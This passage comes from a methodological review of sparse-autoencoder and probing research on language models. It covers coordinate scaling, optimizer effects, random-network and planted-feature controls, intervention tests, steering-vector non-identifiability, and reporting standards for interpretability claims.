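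The weighting of the errors explains only part of the drop in recovery. When Xiao and Wilson corrected the weights in the loss but kept the scaled inputs, recovery rose from 0.484 to 0.628. When they also undid the scaling in the encoder's input and the decoder's output, it reached 0.818. Scaled inputs also change how fast the encoder learns each direction, as they do for a linear probe. With another training procedure, which they had not tuned, the advantage of removing the scaling was about half as large.

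The network's own activations are no more neutral than the logits. Multiplying one coordinate of the final activation by 10 and dividing the matching readout weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but the training loss of an SAE fitted to the rescaled activations weights squared errors in that coordinate 100 times as heavily.

*Whitening* rescales the activations to have variance 1 in every direction, which removes correlations and any dependence on the original units. It also gives directions that contain mostly noise as much weight as the others. An error along a direction with variance 0.0001 counts 10,000 times as much after whitening. In a synthetic test of whether SAEs activated the correct factors, whitening did better than removing the readout's scaling in 34 of 36 comparisons. But on emotional texts in the language model SmolLM2-360M, a whitened SAE with k = 8 explained only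 22% of the variance in the unwhitened activations, compared with 64% for an SAE trained without the readout's scaling.

Reconstruction scores can't settle which coordinates are best, because reconstruction error is itself measured in particular coordinates. Xiao and Wilson compared SAEs on three language models, three text datasets and two values of k. SAEs trained without the readout's scaling reconstructed the unscaled activations better in all 18 cases, and SAEs trained on the logits reconstructed the logits better in 17. Neither result shows which latents describe the network. In all 18 cases, single latents from the SAEs trained without the scaling detected the texts' labels less well than the best individual coordinates of the SAEs' input.

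The research question can justify a choice of coordinates. Logits suit studies of what affects the next token, because they weight each direction by its effect on the output. No weighting is obvious for studies of what an activation contains, so researchers should check whether the latents of interest reappear after whitening or another plausible rescaling.

### When an unfinished fit looks like a better method

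Some differences between coordinate systems shrink with more training. Xiao and Wilson also trained SAEs on a readout with six emotion labels from the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. After 60 epochs, removing the scaling increased the explained share of logit variance by 0.0198. When they continued the same runs to 1,000 epochs, the advantage fell to 0.0016.

More than 90% of the original gap therefore came from stopping early. Someone who stopped at 60 epochs could have reported, with consistent results across seeds, that one coordinate system was better, when they had measured which SAE learned faster. Even at 1,000 epochs, none of the runs met the researchers' criterion for a stable loss, so the remaining gap may also change with more training. In a separate comparison with a learning rate tuned for each method, the difference at k = 4 was too small to distinguish from zero.

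This result doesn't show that longer training would close every such gap. The scale factors of the six-label readout differed by a ratio of only 1.4, compared with 14 to 79 for the full readouts of the three language models. For the full readouts, Xiao and Wilson trained every SAE for 6,000 steps and found gaps of up to 0.097, but they did not test longer training.

### Why Adam's steps depend on the basis

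Most SAE studies use Adam, which adds a dependence on coordinates beyond any that comes from the loss. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, and the entries depend on the axes, so rotating the axes can change the direction of its steps, as it did for sign descent in the earlier example with one observation.

Gradient descent doesn't have this problem. Rotating the weights rotates the gradient in the same way, so every step rotates too and training follows a rotated copy of the same path.

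The effect is measurable in ordinary networks. Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained networks with Adam in randomly rotated coordinates (*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*). Rotating all the weights together slowed training by 16% for GPT-2 and 96% for an image transformer. Rotating each unit's incoming weights separately did no harm.

Rotating an SAE's activations rotates the encoder weights that lead into each latent and the decoder weights that lead out of it. Maes and colleagues found that rotating outgoing weights did slow training, so the decoder is probably more sensitive to rotation than the encoder. But they measured training speed in transformers, and an SAE could train equally fast in two bases and still learn different latents.

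Xiao and Wilson's experiments provide some indirect evidence that the basis has little effect on how well SAEs reconstruct activations. In the three language models, the activations without the readout's scaling are a rotation of the ordinary activations, so the best possible SAE is equally good in both. When they trained SAEs separately in each basis with Adam, the average share of variance explained differed by 0.0002 to 0.0124. In six of the 18 cases, at least one seed reversed which basis had the higher share. The comparison doesn't isolate Adam's role or show whether the latents were the same.

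### What optimizer comparisons have found

The most direct comparison of Adam with plain SGD is in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026). Oursland trained an unusual SAE, a 64-unit encoder with no decoder, on MNIST's handwritten digits. The loss rewards having at least one unit that matches each image, high variance in every unit and low correlation between units. Oursland trained the encoder 24 times, using both optimizers, four learning rates and three seeds, then measured how well a linear probe on the units could identify the digits.

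| Learning rate | SGD loss | SGD probe accuracy | Adam loss | Adam probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −520 | 92.2% | −745 | 92.9% |
| 0.001 | −676 | 92.6% | −999 | 93.5% |
| 0.01 | −795 | 93.6% | −1,215 | 93.5% |
| 0.1 | −967 | 93.5% | −1,420 | 93.1% |

At a learning rate of 0.1, Adam's loss was nearly 50% lower, but its probe accuracy was slightly worse. Oursland concludes that the loss can fall in ways that don't improve the features, but doesn't identify them.

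Adam may have reached a lower loss mostly by making the weights larger. One term in the loss is minus the sum of the logarithms of the 64 variances. Multiplying all the weights and biases by 34 would lower this term by about 450, almost exactly the gap between −967 and −1,420. It would not change the correlations or which images activate each unit. Comparing the sizes of the weights in the two sets of runs would test this explanation.

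The similar accuracies are also weak evidence that the optimizers learned the same features. A linear classifier on the raw pixels already gets about 92%, which left little room for the accuracies to differ. Oursland did not match individual units between the optimizers, and two sets of units can support equally accurate probes without sharing any directions.

Dooms and colleagues report that *Muon*, a newer optimizer, trained their bilinear autoencoders up to five times faster than Adam. Muon updates a whole weight matrix at once and makes all the singular values of the update nearly equal. They also found that starting from orthogonal weights instead of standard random ones gave sparser solutions with slightly worse reconstruction. They mention both findings only briefly, when describing their training setup, and don't compare the resulting latents. If Muon is that much faster, comparing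 it with Adam after a short, fixed number of steps would repeat the problem of the unfinished fit.

Experiments on ordinary networks give a reason to expect different optimizers to produce different SAE latents. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), networks could predict the labels of training images from either a digit or a pixel. The pixel was the more dominant feature in the network trained with Muon, and the digit was more dominant in the one trained with SGD. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) also reports systematic differences between features learned with Muon, Adam and SGD when the architectures and training budgets were the same. These results may not carry over to SAEs, because the networks learned from labels and an SAE learns to reconstruct its input.

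When an SAE's encoder is fixed, its codes are fixed too, so the best decoder can be found exactly by least squares, without an iterative optimizer. In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) alternated between updating the encoder with Adam and solving for the decoder exactly. They compared this with training both parts with Adam, which they label "SGD".

The result depended on the sparsity rule. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the exact solver gave a lower test error than Adam with ReLU, especially when there was little data, and its codes were about 15% sparser. With TopK and a small k, its test error grew rapidly, and even at k = 320 and 640 it did worse than Adam. A plausible reason is that some latents are active on only a few training examples, so the exact solver fits their decoder directions to noise, much as an unpenalized least-squares probe does. Adam would move those directions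 only a little. Budd and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### A fair comparison of optimizers

The direct evidence on optimizers is limited to one small study on digits, a few remarks in a paper about another kind of autoencoder, and a comparison of test errors in which both methods used Adam for the encoder. None of these studies trained standard SAEs on language-model activations with different optimizers and matched their latents one by one.

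Such a study should give each optimizer the same activations in the same order, the same coordinates and the same starting weights, and keep the dictionary size, batch size and decoder normalization rule fixed. TopK would be the easiest sparsity rule to use, because it keeps L0 the same for every optimizer. With an L1 penalty, optimizers using the same λ can have different L0 values while training is unfinished, and a low L0 can itself change the latents.

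Researchers comparing optimizers should tune the learning rate separately for each one, with the same number of trials, because a good value for Adam is usually a poor one for SGD. They should train until both the loss and the latents stop changing.

They should also compare the SAEs at equal reconstruction error, which requires frequent checkpoints. Xiao and Wilson tried this when comparing coordinate systems, using the first checkpoint at which each SAE explained 90% of the logit variance. But they had saved only four checkpoints per run, and one SAE was already well past the target at its checkpoint. On average, the SAEs trained without the readout's scaling explained 0.0127 more of the training variance than those trained on the logits. This difference accounts for most of their apparent 0.0135 advantage on new texts.

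The latents from two optimizers will not match perfectly even if the optimizer makes no difference, because the order of the data affects training. Researchers therefore need to run each optimizer several times with different data orders. If the latents from Adam and SGD differ no more than those from two Adam runs, there is no evidence that the optimizer matters.

A simpler experiment would isolate Adam's dependence on the basis. The researcher rotates the activations and the starting weights by the same random rotation, trains a second SAE with Adam, and rotates its dictionary back. The two dictionaries should be identical under SGD apart from rounding errors, so any larger difference under Adam would come from the choice of axes, which is arbitrary for the residual stream.

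## Testing whether a conclusion belongs to the model or to the fit

Agreement between refits does not show that a conclusion describes the network, whether the refits differ in random seed or in some other way. Researchers therefore also need to run their pipeline on cases with a known answer and to experiment on the network itself. The table lists the tests in the order to run them.

| Test | A pass shows | A failure shows |
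|---|---|---|
| Write the conclusion as a number or a ranking | The other tests can refute it | It is too vague to test |
| Refit, changing one choice at a time | The conclusion doesn't depend on the choices tested | The data don't settle the conclusion |
| Compare the spread across refits with the claimed effect | The effect is larger than the variation from fitting | The effect may come from the fit |
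| Run the pipeline on a network where the conclusion is false | The pipeline can give a negative result | A positive result is not evidence for the conclusion |
| Run it on data with a planted answer | It can find such an answer under those conditions | Its result on the real network is unreliable |
| Intervene on the network | The output responds to the change | Use by the network remains unproven, though the edit may have been too small or in the wrong place |

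### Turning the conclusion into a number

The claim "this direction stores the year of birth" could mean many things. A researcher can make it testable by measuring how much swapping activations along the direction lowers the intervention loss. They should decide beforehand how small a reduction would refute the claim.

One example is the common argument that SAE latents show what the network computes because people can understand them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how readable latents are. Like Paulo and Belrose, they had a language model describe each latent, then scored how often the description correctly predicted whether the latent was active on 100 texts, half of which activated it. They tested 200 latents of a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of inputs, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The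 average score was 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The argument should be tested on the difference in score between a trained and an untrained network, not on that number alone. If readable latents show what a network has learned to compute, a network that has learned nothing should score much lower.

### Refits that the data cannot tell apart

The researcher next lists the fits that would have been equally acceptable before anyone saw the result. One workable rule is to include a refit if its held-out error differs from the original's by no more than the error varies between data splits. A typical list would be:

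| Choice | Refits |
|---|---|
| Seed | New starting weights; separately, a new data order |
| Solver | An exact solution instead of gradient descent, or SGD instead of Adam |
| Stopping time | Half as many steps, and ten times as many |
| Penalty | The range of values with about equal held-out error |
| Parameterization | Plain weights instead of factors; rotated or rescaled coordinates |

Changing one fitting choice at a time shows which choices affect the conclusion. This can miss effects that appear only when two choices change together, so a few random combinations are worth testing too.

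Readability results hold up well when the fitting settings change. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on many layers of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used a similar score, in which a language model judges whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones that activate a latent. On Pythia-160M, they varied the dictionary size eightfold and k twofold, and their main comparisons came out the same way. On the 70M and 410M models, ten times as much training data also made little difference.

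But a score can be stable because it is insensitive. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues also trained an SAE with k = 4 and a dictionary only twice as wide as the residual stream. It reconstructed the activations much less well than their standard SAE, yet its latents scored about the same for readability. Since the score did not reflect this large drop in reconstruction quality, its stability does not show that readability is a robust property of the network.

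### Comparing the spread with the effect

Suppose a probe predicts sentiment more accurately from layer 12 than from layer 11, and over ten seeds the difference averages 2 points with a standard deviation of 3. The standard error of the average is about 0.9, so layer 12 is probably better on average. But the layer 11 probe would still be more accurate in about a quarter of single runs, so a paper that fitted each probe once could easily have reported the opposite ranking.

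Running more seeds shrinks the standard error but not the spread between individual fits. The spread is the relevant measure when a paper interprets a single direction or latent. For a ranking, the share of refits that preserve the order is easier to interpret than either measure.

The scoring procedure can also add noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin tested SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE evaluations, partly by rescoring the same SAE with different seeds. Two of its metrics, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed more than one of his tests, and he advises against using them. Researchers should therefore score the same surrogate several times before attributing differences between surrogates to training.

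### A network where the conclusion is false

A network with random weights has not learned to compute anything, so a method that claims to find learned computations should find none there. Heap and colleagues compared SAEs trained on five versions of each network:

- the trained network;
- a network in which they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained input embeddings and output matrix left in place;
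- the network as it was before its first training step;
- a noise control, which is the trained network with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looks different every time.

The random networks' readability scores were much closer to the trained network's than to the noise control's. Reconstruction scores were broadly similar too. The argument from readability fails this test because networks that have learned nothing also give readable latents.

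This is probably because a random network still receives the same vector every time a word appears. The residual stream carries that vector to later layers, where an SAE can find a direction for it. In one fully randomized network, a latent was active on "Christian" both in "Hans Christian Anderson" and in "Christian leaders", and the language model described it partly as words related to religion. Heap and colleagues also point out that random weights needn't destroy sparse structure. If an activation is x = Dz with a sparse code z, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse code but the dictionary WD instead of D.

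In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) report that a linear probe could read the value of one input from an untrained network's last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. High probe accuracy on a trained network therefore means little until the researcher subtracts the probe accuracy on the untrained network.

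Commenters in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* mostly accepted Heap and colleagues' results but blamed the scoring method, because latents that respond to a single token are the easiest to describe and random networks have many of them. They also pointed out that Anthropic had tried random weights in a one-layer model in its first SAE paper, in 2023. Its researchers found many single-token latents but couldn't make much sense of the other latents. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

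This reply defends SAEs but not the argument from readability. If single-token latents keep the average score high, that score is poor evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues make a similarly limited claim. They first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed the title to place the fault in the metrics. They explicitly do not deny that SAEs capture more from trained networks than from random ones.

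Another measurement in the paper supports that distinction. Heap and colleagues totaled each latent's activation on each vocabulary item and computed the entropy of the resulting distribution. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in trained networks but stayed low in random ones. High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent reflects learning, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. But in Pythia-6.9B, only the trained network had latents that were both readable and active on a wide variety of tokens. The results therefore support a narrower conclusion, that some readable latents, mostly those that respond to more than one token, probably reflect what the network learned.

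### Dictionaries with random parts

Randomizing the surrogate tests whether a score depends on what the SAE learned. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted kinds of SAE alongside ordinary ones:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the decoder directions are random and never change.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, they start random and must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
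- In the *frozen encoder*, the encoder directions are random and never change, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE has 73,728 latents, of which about 160 are active at a time. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best latent. The editing score is explained below. The frozen decoder's directions were drawn to match the covariance of the activations.

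| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 for readability, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the usual metrics don't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each metric, though, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all of them.

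Across all architectures, layers and models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the restricted ones in all 30 comparisons. They also probed significantly better in 21 and edited significantly better in 20, so the results don't show that the two kinds are equally good. Where a difference wasn't significant, three seeds were often too few to tell whether there was one. In the table, for example, the trained SAE beats the frozen decoder by 0.029 in probing accuracy, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.08.

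The restricted SAEs are also still partly trained. Readability and probing scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn useful detectors, so both scores stay high, as expected. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had a readability score above 0.7. Readability is therefore some evidence about what a latent detects, but hardly any about whether the network uses its decoder direction.

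The soft-frozen decoder can also learn. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction has a perpendicular part of length 0.6, which can point in any perpendicular direction. A latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any direction, whereas the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction has practically no chance of lying within the allowed range of any latent, which is right for an exact match but doesn't rule out this partial alignment. Their test of tighter limits suggests that this freedom matters for editing. The score fell from 0.728 at a minimum cosine of 0.8 to 0.681 at 0.95, and to 0.562 when comparable random directions could not move at all.

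### Data with a planted answer

Negative controls test a pipeline for false positives. To test whether it also finds real structure, researchers can plant a known answer in the data. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

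When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3, although it explained about 67% of the variance. JumpReLU SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs (which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size) did about as badly. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of examples and the rarest in fewer than one in 100,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common.

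The earlier caution about concepts that have no latent in a small SAE therefore also applies to SAEs of the correct size, especially when the concept is rare. Checking explained variance does not reveal the problem, because it was the same for the SAE that recovered 43% and those that recovered 7%.

Passing a planted test supports a pipeline only under conditions similar to the test's. On Gemma's activations, restricted TopK SAEs stayed competitive with trained ones, and Korznikov and colleagues take this to suggest that TopK's success was an artefact of the synthetic data. That inference is doubtful because it relies on the same benchmark scores that, by their own argument, can't show whether an SAE has found the right features.

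Adding a known feature to real activations avoids some of the mismatch. The researcher adds a random direction, at a known strength, to the activations of a random set of inputs, then runs the whole pipeline unchanged. Repeating this with weaker and rarer additions shows how strong and how common a feature must be before the pipeline finds it.

### Intervening on the network

An intervention tests whether the network's output responds to what the surrogate found. The editing score in the table comes from RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities. For the fact "Paris is in France", the test replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages the success rates for changing the target fact and preserving the others.

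An edit that does nothing would score 0.5, because it would never change the fact but would always preserve the others. On layer 12, the trained SAE's score of 0.720 is 0.22 above that baseline, while the frozen decoder's 0.554 is only 0.05 above it. On layer 19 and on a layer of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and nearly all the restricted ones scored between 0.48 and 0.52. Those tests can't tell the SAEs apart because none of them had much effect.

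RAVEL also trains a mask that selects which latents to swap, so a good score partly reflects this additional fit. The result gives limited support to the argument about readable latents. It shows that swapping groups of latents chosen with labels can change some of the facts the network outputs, but not that the network uses a particular latent as described. Showing that would require predicting from the description what changing the latent alone will do, then making the change and comparing its effect with that of changing random latents that are active equally often.

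### Edits that open an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that a successful edit can still be misleading, because it can work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. This can be illustrated with two coordinates.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first equals a property, +1 or −1, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 on real inputs, but a later layer would respond if it changed. The network passes the property to its output by another route. A researcher performs an interchange along the direction (1, 1)/√2, from a source where the property is +1 to a base where it is −1. This moves the base activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0.

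Swapping along the direction that combines the two coordinates changes the output, but swapping either coordinate alone does not, because nothing uses the first and the second is 0 in both inputs. The researcher would conclude from the combined swap that the direction carries the property to the output. A method such as DAS, which searches for directions by their effect on the output, can find such combinations even when no one intends it to.

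The researcher can split the direction into the part that later layers use and the part they don't, then repeat the interchange along each. If the part they use has no effect on its own, the original result probably came from an unused pathway. The researcher can also check whether the edited activations lie within the range of real ones. In the example, a second coordinate of 1 would fall outside that range.

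A failed edit is ambiguous too. The network may keep another copy of the property at a different token or layer, or the edit may have been much smaller than the natural variation along that direction.

### Steering vectors with the same effect

Even when adding a vector to an activation has a real effect on the output, other vectors may have the same effect. To first order, adding v changes the logits by Jv, where the *Jacobian* J is the matrix of slopes of each logit with respect to each coordinate of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some direction v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this argument to show that steering vectors are non-identifiable. The same reasoning applies to probes, except that the directions that make no difference there are those along which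 the training data don't vary.

The argument is correct wherever such directions exist. But a steering vector acts on many prompts, so v₀ has to be invisible for all of them. Language models also have far more logits than activation dimensions, so there may be no exactly invisible directions. The number of nearly invisible ones has to be measured empirically.

Venkatesh and Kurapath report that 86% to 94% of activation space has no measurable effect on the logits. They estimated this by counting the directions with almost no variance in activations from 200 prompts, not from the logits themselves. If each prompt supplied one activation, at most 199 directions could have any variance, so at least 95% of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B would count as inert regardless of how the network used them. The reported percentages also match a width of 1,000 dimensions for each model, whereas the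 stated widths would give 93% to 99%.

Low variance doesn't imply low influence, since a network can respond strongly to a change that rarely occurs. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that low variance and low influence coincide, and their logit measurements suggest that they don't. When they added a random perpendicular vector of the same length to each steering vector, the addition changed the logits by 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector itself did.

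They emphasize a different ratio. Adding the perpendicular vector moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing the steering vector with a random one. Geometry accounts for this. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 moves the activation by 1, while replacing a vector of length 1 with a nearly perpendicular one of the same length moves it by about √2. A network equally sensitive to every direction would give a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71. The ratios for Qwen2.5-3B were between 0.67 and 0.73. Those for Llama were lower, as expected if the steering vector affects the logits more than a random vector does.

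The evidence better supports the weaker claim that adding a perpendicular vector mostly leaves traits of the generated text, such as formality and politeness, with similar classifier scores. In the test with ten random vectors, the average difference was below 0.2 standard deviations for every trait. However, these vectors had length one, which may be a small change if the steering vector is much longer. On another set of prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the larger differences to more variable classifier scores, but a larger standard deviation makes a given difference look smaller on this scale.

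Many steering vectors may therefore be equivalent for one trait score and still affect the whole output in clearly different ways. A researcher who wants to find directions that have little or no effect on the output should measure each direction v directly, by averaging the squared length of Jv over many prompts. Shafran and Geva's causal probes already use the opposite extreme, the directions to which the output is most sensitive.

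### Biases that the network and the surrogate share

All the tests so far can miss one kind of error. Suppose training gives some features more variance than others for reasons unrelated to their importance, and the surrogate also favours high-variance features. Every refit will then agree, and interventions on the recovered directions will work, but the surrogate will still leave out important features with low variance.

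Lampinen and colleagues showed that networks represent some features with more variance than others, even when the features play the same role. They trained small networks on 32 binary inputs to give two outputs. One output copied a single input (the easy feature), and the other was 1 if an odd number of four other inputs were 1 (the hard feature). The networks learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. A plot of the two largest principal components showed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature, so the network would have appeared to ignore the hard one.

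Part of the gap came from the order of learning. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Features that appeared in 10% of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones that appeared in half of them. In transformers, features that the network had to output earlier in a sequence tended to take up more variance.

The direction of the bias varies. Image networks with residual connections gave more variance to an object's shape than to its colour, although they learned colour faster. Training with Adam and moderate dropout eventually produced a slight preference for the hard feature. A researcher therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that complex features always have low variance.

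The optimizer used to train the network also matters. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* reports that the *effective rank* of GPT-2's hidden states, averaged over layers, was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. Effective rank equals k if the states spread evenly over k directions. *To Use or not to Use Muon* gives a reason to expect such differences. In deep linear networks, gradient descent learns the strongest components first, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed. So when a network represents a task in few dimensions, this may be due more to its optimizer than to the task.

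Lampinen and colleagues found that networks represent rare features with less variance, and a surrogate that favours high variance makes this imbalance worse. The ridge penalty that worked best for birth years (λ/n = 1.25) keeps 89% of the least-squares weight along a direction with variance 10, but only 7% along one with variance 0.1. SAE training also favours high variance, because leaving out a feature that accounts for 0.1% of the variance lowers explained variance by at most about 0.1 percentage points. In the planted test by Korznikov and colleagues, the features that SAEs missed were the rare ones.

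In a language model, a feature with more variance may well matter more. Lampinen and colleagues deliberately gave their features equal roles, so their result doesn't rule this out, and researchers have to test it for the features they study. One way is to train a small network in which an easy and a hard feature matter equally, as Lampinen and colleagues did, and run the same pipeline on it. If the pipeline recovers mainly the easy feature, the same pattern in a larger network is weak evidence that the larger network mostly computes easy features. Another way is to refit after whitening, which removes the bias toward high-variance directions, and then test any new directions by intervention.

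### What to report

A paper that draws a conclusion about a network from a surrogate should report:

1. The conclusion as a number or ranking, and the result that would have refuted it.
2. The complete fitting procedure, including the scaling of the activations, starting weights, optimizer, learning rate, batch size, number of steps, penalty and number of examples.
3. Every refit, including those that changed the conclusion, and the spread across them.
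4. The result of the same pipeline on a network with random weights and, for SAEs, on dictionaries with random parts.
5. How much of a planted answer the pipeline recovered, and how weak or rare a feature it could still find.
6. The effect of each intervention next to the effects of no edit and of random edits of the same size, with the outputs measured and the typical size of natural changes along the direction.
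7. Whether the evidence shows that the activations contain the property, that the network uses it, or that it uses this particular direction.
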